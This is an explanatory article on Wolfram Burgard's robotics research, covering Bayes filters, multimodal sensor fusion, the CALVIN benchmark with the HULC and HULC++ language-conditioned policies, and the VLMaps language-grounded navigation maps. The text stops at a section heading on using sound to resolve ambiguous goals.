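# Wolfram Burgard's research on language, foundation models and deep learning for robots

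## From probabilistic robotics to deep learning for perception, 2015–2024

Wolfram Burgard is a computer scientist who helped establish probabilistic robotics, the branch of robotics that treats a robot's position and surroundings as quantities to estimate under uncertainty. He headed a mobile robot laboratory in Bonn from 1996 to 1999, was a professor at the University of Freiburg from June 1999 to February 2021, and has been a founding chair at the University of Technology Nuremberg since 2022. His group's robots Rhino (1997) and Minerva (1998) worked in museums in Bonn and Washington, and in 2012 the robot Obelix travelled by itself from the engineering campus to the centre of Freiburg. He co-wrote the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005) and received the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award, in 2009. When the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave him its pioneer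 award, the University of Technology Nuremberg (2025) quoted his aim of building machines that can "not only perceive their environment, but also understand it". Much of his groups' work since about 2015 has aimed to help robots understand their environment.

The central tool of probabilistic robotics is the Bayes filter. The robot keeps a probability for every place where it might be. When it moves, it shifts these probabilities and blurs them a little, because wheels slip. When a sensor reading arrives, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that reading at that place:

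bel(xₜ) ∝ p(zₜ | xₜ) · Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the position at time t, uₜ the movement, zₜ the sensor reading, and the sum runs over all earlier positions. A robot that detects a door in a corridor with three identical doors spreads its belief over all three. If it then drives two metres and detects another door, only doors two metres apart remain plausible. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) applies the same reasoning when there is no map yet, so the robot builds the map while working out its position in it.

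The probabilistic approach gave robots an explicit map and measure of uncertainty, but little knowledge of what the objects around them were. Each cell in a classical grid map records only whether something blocks the way, so a chair, a suitcase and a kneeling person can look the same on the map.

### Concepts behind the later systems

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the mug in the sink. Its camera supplies an RGB-D image, a colour image that also records the distance at each pixel. Linking the words "mug" and "sink" to two particular objects in the room is called grounding.

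Recent systems do much of this with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, usually from the internet, and reused for many tasks. GPT-3 is an example for text and DINOv2 for images. Such a network turns an image, a pixel or a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the embedding of a mug should be closer to that of a cup than to that of a car.

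A vision-language model is a foundation model trained on images paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Training takes a batch of N captioned pictures, computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a · b / (|a| |b|). After training, a user can type "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a bowl" and assign a new picture to the more similar text. CLIP is open-vocabulary because it handles object names given as free text, not only a fixed list of classes. It is also zero-shot here because it was not trained on this particular task, although its pretraining data may well have included many pictures of mugs.

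To move the mug, a robot needs a policy, a function that turns what it senses and its goal into its next action, such as "gripper two centimetres to the left". Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce actions recorded while people steered the robot, for instance in fifty demonstrations of putting a mug in a sink. Play data are recordings of people steering the robot with no assigned task, opening drawers and pushing blocks. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

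"Clear the table" is a long-horizon task, one made of several steps that must succeed one after another. Errors compound, so a robot that completes each step 90 per cent of the time completes five in a row only 59 per cent of the time. The main score in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark from Freiburg, is average sequence length, the mean number of instructions a robot completes in a row out of five. The robot above would score about 3.7.

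### Learning how far to trust a sensor

The Freiburg perception work of 2015 began with a smaller problem, naming a single household object. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition* (Eitel, Springenberg and colleagues, including Burgard, 2015) used one convolutional neural network (a network that passes small learned filters across an image) for colour and another for depth. A further layer joined their outputs before a classifier chose among 51 categories. This is called late fusion, whereas early fusion stacks the depth values onto the colour image at the input.

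Labelled depth images were scarce, so the team coloured each depth image on a scale from red for near to blue for far. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could then process the depth images as if they were photographs. On the Washington RGB-D Object dataset, the system combining colour and depth named 91.3 per cent of objects correctly, against 84.1 per cent for colour alone, 83.8 per cent for depth alone and 89.4 per cent for the best earlier method. The gain over the earlier method is modest, since results varied by about 1.4 points across the ten test splits, but the gain over colour or depth alone is much clearer.

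Recognizing objects is harder in real kitchens because depth cameras return no reading from many shiny surfaces. Eitel and colleagues collected 50,000 patterns of missing readings from real recordings and applied them at random to half of the depth images in training. Accuracy on six classes in cluttered scenes rose from 79.1 to 82.1 per cent. It rose nine points for caps but fell one point for flashlights, perhaps because the added gaps can erase a small object entirely.

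The fusion layer in that system kept the same weights in a bright hall and in a dark corridor. Mees, Eitel and Burgard (2017), in *Choosing Smartly*, made the balance depend on the scene. Their people detector has one expert network per sensor, and a small gating network reads the experts' high-level features and outputs weights that add up to one:

F = g(colour) · f(colour) + g(depth) · f(depth)

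Here f is an expert's class scores and g is its weight. The team trained the experts first, froze them, and then trained the gate on a separate set of images. For the test, a robot drove from a dark interior into a street at dusk. The gated system reached an average precision of 80.4 (a score out of 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are right). Ordinary late fusion reached 72.0, depth alone 71.6 and colour alone 70.0. In one dark frame, the gate weighted colour at 0.38 and depth at 0.62. Switching entirely to the sensor with the higher weight scored 71.0, so the graded weighting helped.

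That eight-point gain comes from a single test drive of 1,066 frames. The gate beat late fusion by 0.6 points on an older dataset from fixed cameras in a university hall, where conditions hardly change.

Abhinav Valada and Burgard carried the idea over to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Their AdapNet (2017) was a segmentation network light enough for a robot, with parallel filters that cover small details and wide context at once. Valada, Mohan and Burgard (2018), in *Self-Supervised Model Adaptation for Multimodal Semantic Segmentation*, improved it and ran two copies of its encoder side by side, one per sensor. Where the gate of Mees and colleagues sets one weight per sensor for each candidate detection, the new fusion block sets a weight for every feature at every image location. It stacks the two feature maps into one map X, squeezes X through a narrow layer,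 expands it again, and turns the result into numbers s between 0 and 1. It then multiplies X by s, entry by entry, and merges the product:

s = σ(W₂ · δ(W₁ · X)), fused = W₃ · (s ∘ X)

The W terms are learned filters, δ sets negative values to zero, and σ maps values to the range from 0 to 1. "Self-supervised" refers only to the weighting, because nobody labels which sensor to rely on. The segmentation is still trained on images that people have labelled pixel by pixel.

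The score in the table is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the network or the annotator assigned to that class, then averages the results over all classes.

| Results of Valada and colleagues, mIoU in per cent | Colour only | Depth only | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (real streets, 11 classes) | 80.80 | 67.66 | 82.64 |
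| ScanNet (real interiors) | 52.92 | 54.19 | 66.34 |
| Freiburg Forest (real forest tracks) | 83.09 | 73.93 | 83.81 |
| Synthia sequences (rendered streets, 12 weather and light conditions) | 49.27 | 67.07 | 76.51 |

The gain depends on the quality of the depth data. Synthia is a computer-generated city with exact depth values even for structures hundreds of metres away. No robot has depth data that good, so the 27-point gain is a best case. On real streets, where stereo depth degrades with distance, the block added less than two points. That was still better than averaging the two networks' predictions, which scored 79.44 on Cityscapes, below colour alone.

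These results are now of historical interest, but newer designs still use the gate. *VLC Fusion* (Taparia, 2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to identify the conditions in a scene, with descriptions as specific as "dusty desert dusk", and sets the sensor weights from its output. The model uses general knowledge from pretraining for a task that the Freiburg gates had to learn from each project's own recordings.

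### Localization inside a network

By 2018 the group was also trying deep networks for localization, where the Bayes filter had been a core method. *VLocNet++* (Radwan, Valada and Burgard, 2018) takes two consecutive images from one ordinary camera and outputs the camera's position and orientation, its movement between the two images, and a semantic segmentation. The three tasks share information. A fusion layer with a learned weight for each feature channel feeds segmentation features into the localization branch, so the kind of surface in view can inform the position estimate. The training error combines the distance between the estimated and true pose with a term that grows when the step between successive estimates disagrees with the actual motion.

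On Microsoft's 7-Scenes benchmark of small indoor spaces, the localization branch alone had a median position error of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.8 for its predecessor, VLocNet. It located 96.4 per cent of test images to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees, and joint training on several tasks raised that to 99.2 per cent. The best earlier method, which used a 3D model of the scene, reached about 76 per cent. On DeepLoc, the team's outdoor dataset from a university campus, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.37 metres.

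However, the training and test drives cover the same area. The network stores the place in its weights, so it must be retrained for each new building. It also outputs a single pose with no estimate of uncertainty, whereas a Bayes filter in the corridor with three doors would keep three candidates. The true positions for DeepLoc came from a laser-based SLAM system, so the network was trained on the output of the older method.

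### The 2018 stocktaking

*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) addresses these difficulties directly. Burgard is the ninth of its eleven authors. The paper grew out of a 2016 workshop called "Are the Skeptics Right?" and collects the views of the workshop's speakers and organizers, so no single passage can be taken as Burgard's own opinion.

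They start from the premise that a robot turns images into actions, while a classifier turns them into information. A wrong label that would only lower a score on a benchmark can kill someone in a driverless car. Engineers therefore learn little about the cases that matter from an average over a fixed dataset, because it hides the conditions under which the errors occur.

Two of the problems they list concern confidence. The first is that the scores from a network's final layer typically add up to one but are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten. A Bayes filter cannot properly combine such scores with other evidence. The second is that networks cannot handle unknown classes. A classifier trained only on mugs and bowls has to divide its whole score between the two even when the camera shows a hedgehog, and it may choose one with high confidence.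 Sünderhauf and colleagues ranked learning abilities on a scale from 0 to 5 and put the leading object detectors of the day at 0. The Freiburg fusion networks had the same weaknesses. They chose from fixed class lists, and the 0.62 weight that the gate gave to the depth camera was fitted to reduce training error, with no test of whether it matched the sensor's real reliability.

Researchers are still working on the first problem. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) starts from pretrained camera and laser detectors and converts their raw confidence into log-likelihood ratios, which suit Bayesian combination. It then weights each sensor by context.

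The 2018 paper also discusses whether learning should replace explicit models. Physical models apply broadly and need little data, but they fail when their parameters are slightly off. Networks are robust within the range of their training data but unreliable outside it. The authors imagine a network that learns to track a quadcopter from unlimited data. Either it ends up representing a Bayes filter, which an engineer could have used instead, or it does better because it has found structure that the filter misses. Engineers can learn from that structure only if they can extract it from the network's weights, which the authors concede is difficult. Training data are also limited in practice. The authors calculate that a simple reaching task which a robot arm learned in 24 hours of simulation would take 53 days of non-stop practice on the real arm.

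### Ten labelled images

In perception, labels are the hardest data to obtain. In *A Good Foundation is Worth Many Labels*, Vödisch, Petek and colleagues (2024), with Burgard as last author, studied how far pretrained features can replace them. Their system, PASTEL, performs panoptic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class and separates individual objects, such as two parked cars. It builds on DINOv2, which learned from images without any human labels. Eitel's networks also started from pretrained weights, but those were learned from photographs that people had labeled by hand.

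PASTEL leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains two small networks on its features, one to predict each pixel's class and one to predict whether the pixel lies on an object's edge. To separate objects, it links nearby pixels with a strength of exp(−β · d), where d is the highest edge score on the straight line between them and β sets how sharply the link weakens as d grows. It then cuts the resulting graph where the links are weakest, which still works when a predicted outline has small gaps.

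PASTEL can be trained on ten labelled street images from Cityscapes, which take one annotator about a day and a half to label. It then reaches 63.3 mIoU and a panoptic quality of 41.3, a score that also penalizes missed and wrongly divided objects. Mask2Former, a leading network trained on the full labelled set, reaches 82.9 and 66.6, about 20 and 25 points higher. With 100 labelled images and a larger DINOv2, PASTEL narrows these gaps to 7.4 and 15.9 points.

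The method built on top of the pretrained features also matters. When Vödisch and colleagues refitted older label-saving methods with DINOv2 and trained them on ten images, those methods reached at most 53.0 mIoU. Speed is the larger obstacle on a robot, since PASTEL needs about 200 seconds per image. The team therefore used PASTEL to label images offline and trained a fast network on those labels. That network reached a panoptic quality of 44.8, slightly better than PASTEL itself, compared with 59.2 for the same network trained on human labels.

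The list of classes stays fixed throughout. PASTEL can mark cars and pedestrians because annotators labeled examples of them in the ten images. It cannot search for "the blue thermos". A robot needs visual features that share an embedding space with language, as CLIP's do, to find an object from a phrase like that.

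## Teaching a robot arm to follow instructions, 2021–2023

Around 2021, several laboratories were training policies to follow requests phrased in everyday language, but each used its own robot, tasks and definition of success, so it was hard to tell which ideas worked. The Freiburg group built a common benchmark in simulation, *CALVIN* (Composing Actions from Language and Vision), and published it with training data and a first baseline (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022, with Burgard as last author). Oier Mees, a joint first author of CALVIN and of the two systems that followed it, HULC and HULC++, was Burgard's doctoral student. He defended his dissertation, *Interactive Language Instructable Robot Learning* (Mees, 2023), in May 2023.

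### The CALVIN benchmark

CALVIN has four simulated rooms, called A, B, C and D. Each contains a robot arm and a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a button for a green light, a switch for a light bulb and three coloured blocks. The rooms differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. The 34 tasks are defined by changes in the simulator's state. For example, the arm must pull the drawer out at least 10 centimetres to open it, and raise a block at least 5 centimetres to lift it from the table.

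Three untrained people steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset for about 24 hours in total, roughly six hours in each room. They knew nothing about the tasks and were told only to "explore the environment without dropping objects from the table". The team then added language labels to 1 per cent of these play data, to imitate a real project where labels are expensive. A program searched the recordings for moments when an operator happened to complete a task, and labelled each moment with one of about 400 phrasings collected from crowd workers.

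The main test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as moving the slider left, lifting the red block from it, stacking the block, toggling the light and knocking down the stack. The instructions use wordings that did not appear in the policy's training data. The simulator gives the next instruction after each success, and the chain ends at the first failure. The average sequence length is the mean number of instructions completed per chain, which equals the sum of the shares of chains that complete at least one instruction, at least two, and so on up to five.

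Researchers can train a policy in room D alone (D→D), in all four rooms (ABCD→D), or in only A, B and C (ABC→D). They then test it in D, which is new to the policy in the third case.

The first baseline was multi-context imitation learning, an existing method by Corey Lynch and Pierre Sermanet. It completed 53.9 per cent of single tasks but only 0.08 per cent of full chains when trained and tested in room D. In the unseen room, no version of it completed four instructions in a row.

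Mees and colleagues traced some of the failures to the arm's starting pose, which heavily affected success. The single-task test begins from a frame of a recorded demonstration, where the arm's pose may reveal what comes next, while a chain begins from a neutral pose. The policy also sometimes moved the blue block when told to move the red one, because its text embeddings for the two instructions were very similar.

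### How HULC works

In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022), Mees, Hermann and Burgard compared the design choices in such systems one by one and combined the best into HULC (Hierarchical Universal Language Conditioned Policies).

HULC has to learn from recordings that have no stated purpose. It does this by relabelling. The training program cuts out windows of 20 to 32 time steps, about a second of play, and treats the last image of each window as the goal. Whatever the operator did in that second becomes a correct demonstration of how to reach that image. Training then maximizes

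Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where π is the policy, aₜ the recorded action, sₜ what the cameras captured and g the goal. For the labelled 1 per cent, g is the sentence instead of the image. Both kinds of goal train the same policy, so it can learn most of its motor skills from unlabelled play and needs the sentences mainly to connect words with outcomes.

People do the same task in different ways. One operator may reach around a block from the left and another from the right, and a policy that averaged the two would hit the block. HULC therefore gives the policy a latent plan, a code for the general course of the movement. During training, a transformer compresses the whole window into 32 categorical variables with 32 possible classes each. A smaller network, the plan sampler, learns to predict this code from the first image and the goal alone. Only the sampler can supply the plan on a live robot,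 because the rest of the window has not happened yet.

The local policy receives the plan, the instruction and the image from the camera on the gripper. It outputs a small shift and rotation relative to the gripper, and whether to open or close it. A drawer handle looks much the same from the gripper wherever the drawer is, so the policy does not have to memorize positions on the desk.

To reduce the confusion between red and blue blocks, HULC also uses a contrastive loss, the same matching of true pairs against mismatched ones that trains CLIP, with windows of video in place of photographs and instructions in place of captions. The whole objective is

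L = L_act + β · L_KL + λ · L_contrast

L_act is the error in predicting the recorded actions. L_KL measures how much the sampler's plans differ from those of the transformer with access to the whole window, and L_contrast measures the alignment of video and text. The team set β to 0.01 and λ to 3. The network has 47 million parameters, and training takes 45 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, according to the code repository by Mees, Hermann and Burgard.

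### What made the difference

The team removed or replaced one component at a time and retrained the system in room D.

| Version | Average sequence length (D→D) |
|---|---|
| Original baseline, two cameras | 0.41 |
| Baseline with relative actions | 1.82 |
| Full HULC | 2.64 |
| HULC with continuous instead of categorical plans | 2.39 |
| HULC without the contrastive loss | 2.29 |
| HULC without the local policy | 2.24 |
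| HULC with the arm's own pose as an extra input | 2.20 |
| HULC without random image shifts | 1.99 |
| HULC with CLIP encoders | 2.42 |

The biggest jump, from 0.41 to 1.82, came when the baseline switched from predicting where the gripper should be in the room to predicting how far to move it from its current position. This switch may not account for the whole jump, because Mees and colleagues also shifted the training images at random by a few pixels for all the baselines they trained. The 0.41 comes from the original CALVIN experiments, which did not use such shifts. In HULC, leaving out the shifts lowered the score by 0.65 instructions, more than removing any of the new components did.

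The policy performed worse when it was given the arm's pose as input. The authors think it again inferred the task from the arm's starting position and relied less on the instruction.

HULC normally processes images with small networks trained from scratch and text with MiniLM, a compact language model tuned to recognize paraphrases. Replacing both with CLIP's encoders lowered the score from 2.64 to 2.42. Burgard and his coauthors suspect that CLIP's training photographs were too unlike the simulator's plain graphics. For text, the kind of pretraining mattered more than model size. With DistilRoBERTa, a larger language model, HULC scored 2.21. Tuning DistilRoBERTa on sentence similarity raised the score to 2.50, still below the score with MiniLM.

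### Five steps in a row, and a new room

HULC completed the first instruction in 82.7 per cent of chains. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, it would complete all five in 0.827⁵, or about 39 per cent, but it did so in only 28.3 per cent. When all previous steps had succeeded, HULC completed the second, third, fourth and fifth steps 78, 78, 76 and 74 per cent of the time, calculated by dividing each rate in the results by the one before it.

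The later steps are therefore a little harder than the first. One likely reason is that the arm starts the first step from a neutral pose and every later step from wherever it stopped, among blocks it has moved. The mix of tasks also changes, because a chain cannot begin with placing a block that the gripper is not yet holding.

HULC's performance fell far more in a new room than over a long chain of instructions. When trained on data from all four rooms, it completed an average of 3.06 instructions per chain in room D. When trained only on eighteen hours of play in the other three rooms, which were similar, it averaged 0.67 and completed only 1.1 per cent of full chains. Training on just six hours of play in room D gave an average of 2.64.

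In the HULC repository and in the CALVIN repository by Mees, Hermann and colleagues, the developers warn of a "major bug" that attached wrong language labels to the ABC and ABCD datasets. They supply corrected files but do not state whether the multi-room results, 3.06 and 0.67, came from the faulty data, so either number may be off. The bug is unlikely to explain such a large gap, though, because it affected both datasets. The score of RoboFlamingo, a later system from another group, also dropped sharply, from 4.09 with all four rooms to 2.48 with room D unseen.

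### HULC++ on a real arm

HULC uses a single network to learn both how to find objects and how to handle them. *Grounding Language with Visual Affordances over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Borja-Diaz and Burgard, 2022) introduced HULC++, which separates the two tasks.

An affordance is a place on an object where a robot can act on it, such as the handle of a drawer. The team extracted affordances from play data without labeling any by hand. When an operator closes the gripper, there is probably something worth holding at that spot. The program projects the gripper's position into the camera image and marks that pixel in the preceding frames, along with the instruction if that stretch of data has one. A network trained on these examples takes an image and an instruction and outputs a heat map of likely target pixels and an estimate of their depth.

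On a new instruction, the robot compares its gripper's position in the image with the most likely target pixel:

π(a | s, l) = (1 − α) · π_mod(a | s) + α · π_free(a | s, l)

If the gripper is further away than a threshold distance, a conventional motion planner moves the arm towards the target. Once the gripper is close, a learned policy based on HULC takes over, so the policy only has to learn the last few centimetres.

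In simulation (D→D), a retrained HULC scored 2.69, and the affordance model raised this to 2.93. Starting the affordance model from R3M, a set of image features pretrained for robot manipulation, raised the score to 3.30, whereas CLIP's pretrained features had not helped HULC. The affordance model, which learns where to reach, needed less training data than the policy, which learns what to do there. The score hardly changed, at 2.92, when the affordance model had a quarter of the data and the policy had all of it, but it fell to 2.18 when the amounts were reversed.

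The team ran the real-world test with a Franka Emika Panda arm at a table modelled on CALVIN's desks, with a drawer, a sliding door, coloured blocks and three coloured lights. The training data consisted of nine hours of play. Annotators described 3,605 short windows of it, less than 1 per cent of the total. The team tested 25 tasks, ten times each.

| Real-robot results of Mees and colleagues | HULC++ | HULC | BC-Z |
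|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 25 tasks | 65.2% | 42.4% | 16.6% |
| Move the slider left | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Close the drawer | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Stack the blocks | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Place the block in the slider | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Average number of tasks in a row | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

BC-Z, an imitation learning method from Google, learned only from the labelled windows, which explains much of its poor performance. Its success rates on the 25 tasks average 12 per cent, not the 16.6 per cent given in the paper. With ten trials per task, a difference of 10 or 20 points on any single task means little, but HULC++ did better than HULC on all 25.

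The last row of the table shows results for longer requests such as "tidy up the workspace and turn off the lights", which GPT-3 split into steps. Its prompt contained a few examples, each with a short scene description, a request and the matching code, such as open_drawer() followed by pick_and_place('red', 'drawer'). GPT-3 wrote similar code for each new request, and the system turned each line into a plain-language instruction for the robot.

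The average of 6.4 steps is hard to reconcile with the average success rate of 65.2 per cent. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete fewer than two steps on average before its first failure. An average of 6.4 requires a success rate of about 86 per cent per step. The requests may have relied on the easier tasks, or the team may have counted differently from CALVIN.

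Among other limitations, Mees and colleagues note that the robot could not detect whether a step had worked, so it spent a fixed time on each before moving on. They also note that GPT-3 had no access to the camera, so someone had to give it a correct description of the scene.

### CALVIN in 2026

Large pretrained models have since brought the unseen-room score close to the maximum of five. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an open vision-language-action model, scores 4.75 on ABC→D, where HULC scored 0.67. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026), a vision-language-action model built on diffusion, starts from a scrambled output and refines all of it in parallel. It scores slightly higher, at 4.78. That score very probably refers to the unseen room too, because the earlier result it improves on, DreamVLA's 4.44, is listed as an ABC→D score in *SMILE* (2026). Without its world model, the part that predicts how the scene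 will look, *MMaDA-VLA* scores 4.08.

Reinforcement learning produced similar scores. In *π_RL* (2025), the vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 3.84 after imitation learning on rooms A, B and C, and 4.72 after further practice in the simulator. *StructRL* (2026) raised this to 4.78 with less jerky exploration. The reinforcement learning scores measure performance in an unseen room only if the practice excluded room D.

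Differences of a few hundredths between the top scores mean little, because scores for the same model vary much more between laboratories. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) ran ten released policies under CALVIN's official limit of 360 time steps per instruction. π0.5 scored 3.73, while another group had reported 4.31. The 3D Diffuser Actor scored 1.93, down from a published 3.35 that was obtained with a longer limit.

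Training in the test room also seems to give less of an advantage than it once did. HULC did four times better after training in room D alone than after training in the other three rooms. For π0.5, *CAC-VLA* (2026) reports 3.64 after training in room D alone, slightly less than the 3.84 π0.5 reached after training in the other three. The two figures come from different teams, but they suggest that a pretrained model can transfer skills between rooms well enough for the extra data to outweigh the benefit of training in the test room.

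The Xiaomi model completed the first instruction in every chain, but all five instructions in only 88.1 per cent of chains. All its failures came after the first instruction, when its own actions had already begun to change the scene.

Even a perfect score would leave much untested. The designers deliberately limited the objects to single-coloured blocks, and every fixture in room D also appears in the training rooms, in a different place and with a different surface. The desk, the arm and the fixed camera stand in the same position throughout. The simulator also confirms each success before issuing the next instruction, information that HULC++ lacked on the real table.

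### Memory or skill?

A sharper criticism is that policies score well on simulated benchmarks because they have memorized the scenes. The strongest evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark whose standard tests closely resemble its training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the success rates of models that had scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO fell sharply when the objects were in new positions or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while two other leading models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded.

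*Beyond Which* (2026) lists scores on CALVIN and LIBERO-PRO side by side.

| Model | CALVIN, average sequence length | LIBERO-PRO, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.27 | 47.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.10 | 23.3% |
| π0.5 | 4.31 | 53.3% |
| X-VLA | 4.43 | 44.8% |
| The new model in *Beyond Which* | 4.46 | 62.2% |

OpenVLA scores lowest of the five models on CALVIN but beats two of the others on LIBERO-PRO. A high CALVIN score is therefore a poor predictor of a model's performance on altered scenes in other benchmarks.

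An argument in CALVIN's favour is that its data is more plentiful and varied. *CounterAlign* (2026) reports an average of about 41,800 recorded time steps per task, against 6,800 in LIBERO, with more varied situations and movements. With that data, plain imitation learning reaches 3.93 in the unseen room, and a method designed to discourage shortcuts adds only 0.10. *VLM4VLA* (2026) uses the ABC→D split so that large models cannot rely on familiar colour schemes. Models tested on LIBERO are also becoming less sensitive to altered scenes. On LIBERO-Plus, another set of altered LIBERO scenes, OpenVLA succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time without training on the alterations, while a 2026 model, LaST₀, reached 73.2 per cent, according to *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

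Pakdamansavoji ran the most direct test on CALVIN itself, changing the scene while the arm was already moving, for example by shifting a block, the camera or the lighting. The ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 percentage points on the instruction in progress. These averages somewhat understate the loss, because in 19 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the policy, the planned change never took place and the original outcome stood. When a block moved, the gripper turned towards its new position within a few steps, and only 27 of 150 failed attempts passed through the old one, so the policies were not replaying stored movements.

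Changes to the view sometimes did more harm. X-VLA's success rate fell from 82.8 to 49.4 per cent when the camera was shifted from the start of an instruction. All four CALVIN rooms use the same camera position, so training on their data does not prepare a policy for a camera that has moved.

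## Putting language into maps, 2022–2025

The robot arm in CALVIN can see the whole desk, but a mobile robot sent to the sofa may be two rooms away from it, so it needs a record of where things are. Of the tools available in 2022, CLIP could recognize a sofa in a photograph but could not locate it in the building, while a SLAM map recorded precise positions without object names.

Two existing systems worked around the gap. LM-Nav stored photographs as points on a route graph and drove to the one that best matched the instruction. CLIP on Wheels (CoW) used CLIP to highlight areas that might contain the named object and headed for the nearest. Neither could go to a place "between the sofa and the TV", which is bare floor. In *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (2022), Chenguang Huang and Oier Mees in Freiburg, Andy Zeng at Google, and Burgard in Nuremberg tried to get both abilities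 from a single map, which they called VLMaps.

### How VLMaps works

The robot drives through the rooms and records RGB-D images, while a SLAM system estimates the camera's pose for each one. LSeg, a network trained to divide images into regions by free-text labels, then gives every pixel an embedding in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. CLIP produces only one embedding for a whole image, so it cannot separate a sofa's pixels from a wall's.

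The depth reading turns each pixel into a point in the building:

P = T · D(u) · K⁻¹ · u

Here u is the pixel's position in the image, K⁻¹ converts it into a direction from the lens, D(u) is the measured depth, and T converts the camera's coordinates into the building's. The program ignores the point's height and assigns the pixel's embedding to the grid cell directly below. A cell receives many embeddings, from several frames and heights, and stores their average.

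To search the map, a user supplies a list of words such as "sofa", "TV" and "other". CLIP's text encoder turns them into embeddings, and one matrix multiplication compares every cell with every word:

S = Q · Eᵀ

Each row of Q is the embedding of a cell, and each row of E is the embedding of a word. Each cell is labeled with the word that has the highest score in its row of S. The user can change the list of words at any time without sending the robot out again. However, every cell gets a label even if none of the words fits, so the result depends on which words are in the list.

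As in HULC++, a language model turns the instruction into code, here with seventeen examples in its prompt. For "move between the sofa and the TV", the correct code is one line, robot.move_in_between('sofa', 'TV'). That function looks up the map cells labelled "sofa" and "TV" and computes the point halfway between them. A conventional planner then finds a path there. The language model only chooses functions and fills in names and numbers. Programmers decided beforehand how far "to the left of" is. When there are several sofas, the functions take the nearest one in front of the robot.

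The same map can serve different robots. A drone can fly over a table that would block a robot on wheels, so each robot gets its own list of obstacle words. The program marks a cell as blocked if its label is on the list and the depth data show something there. In simulation, a drone reached its first goal 53 per cent of the time with the wheeled robot's obstacle map and 56 per cent with its own. A score that also penalizes detours rose from 41.8 to 45.4. The gain is small, and the method carries a risk because a piece of wall mislabelled as "sofa" is left out of the drone's obstacle map.

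### Recognition errors and other errors

Huang and colleagues tested VLMaps in Habitat, a simulator, with scans of real homes. The first test had 91 sequences, each requiring the robot to visit four objects one after another, such as a chair and then a sink, and stop within a metre of each. The second test had 21 routes with four spatial goals each, such as "east of the table". CLIP Map is VLMaps with CLIP's image features in place of LSeg's. The last row shows the results for a robot using the simulator's own, perfectly labelled map.

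| Share of runs that reached at least this many goals in a row, per cent | Objects: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Spatial goals: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Nav | 26 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CoW | 42 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 33 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP Map | 33 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VLMaps | 59 | 34 | 22 | 15 | 62 | 33 | 14 | 10 |
| Perfect map | 91 | 78 | 71 | 67 | 76 | 48 | 33 | 29 |

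Comparing VLMaps with the perfect map gives an estimate of how many failures come from wrong labels. Of the 364 object goals, counted individually, the robot reached 59 per cent with VLMaps and 85 per cent with the perfect map, so wrong labels account for roughly 26 of the 41 percentage points of failure. Most failures on spatial goals seem to have other causes. The robot missed the first spatial goal in 38 per cent of runs with VLMaps and in 24 per cent with the perfect map, though subtracting these figures gives only a rough estimate because a run can go wrong in more than one way. Possible causes are the generated code, the fixed distances for "left" and "right", and the path planner, but the team did not separate them. Perfect labels would have raised the number of full spatial routes completed from two in 21 to six.

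Driving to a sofa, unlike pushing a block, leaves the scene unchanged, and VLMaps' errors did not accumulate over a sequence as HULC's did. VLMaps reached four object goals in a row 15 per cent of the time, compared with the 12 per cent expected if each goal were independent (0.59⁴).

VLMaps' accuracy varies widely between categories. It labels 92.3 per cent of the floor plan correctly, but about 40 per cent of the plan is walls, which are easy to label. The intersection over union is 77 per cent for chairs, 14 for tables, below 2 for cabinets and shelves, and zero for "seating". Huang and colleagues attribute the zero to LSeg's training on labelled segmentation data, which may not have included the word "seating", so the network gives a bench much the same embedding as a chair or sofa. An open-vocabulary map may therefore still have nothing useful to match a word with. The team also attributes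 errors to averaging the embeddings of everything above a cell, which can make the map show a sink on a table where there is none.

On a real robot in one furnished room, the system reached 10 of 20 goals. Three of those successes were on commands such as "move 3 meters right and then move 2 meters left", which require no object recognition. The team traced the failures to inaccurate depth readings, which blur the map, and to imprecise movement. They add that VLMaps cannot tell similar objects apart in a cluttered room.

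### Adding sound to settle ambiguous goals

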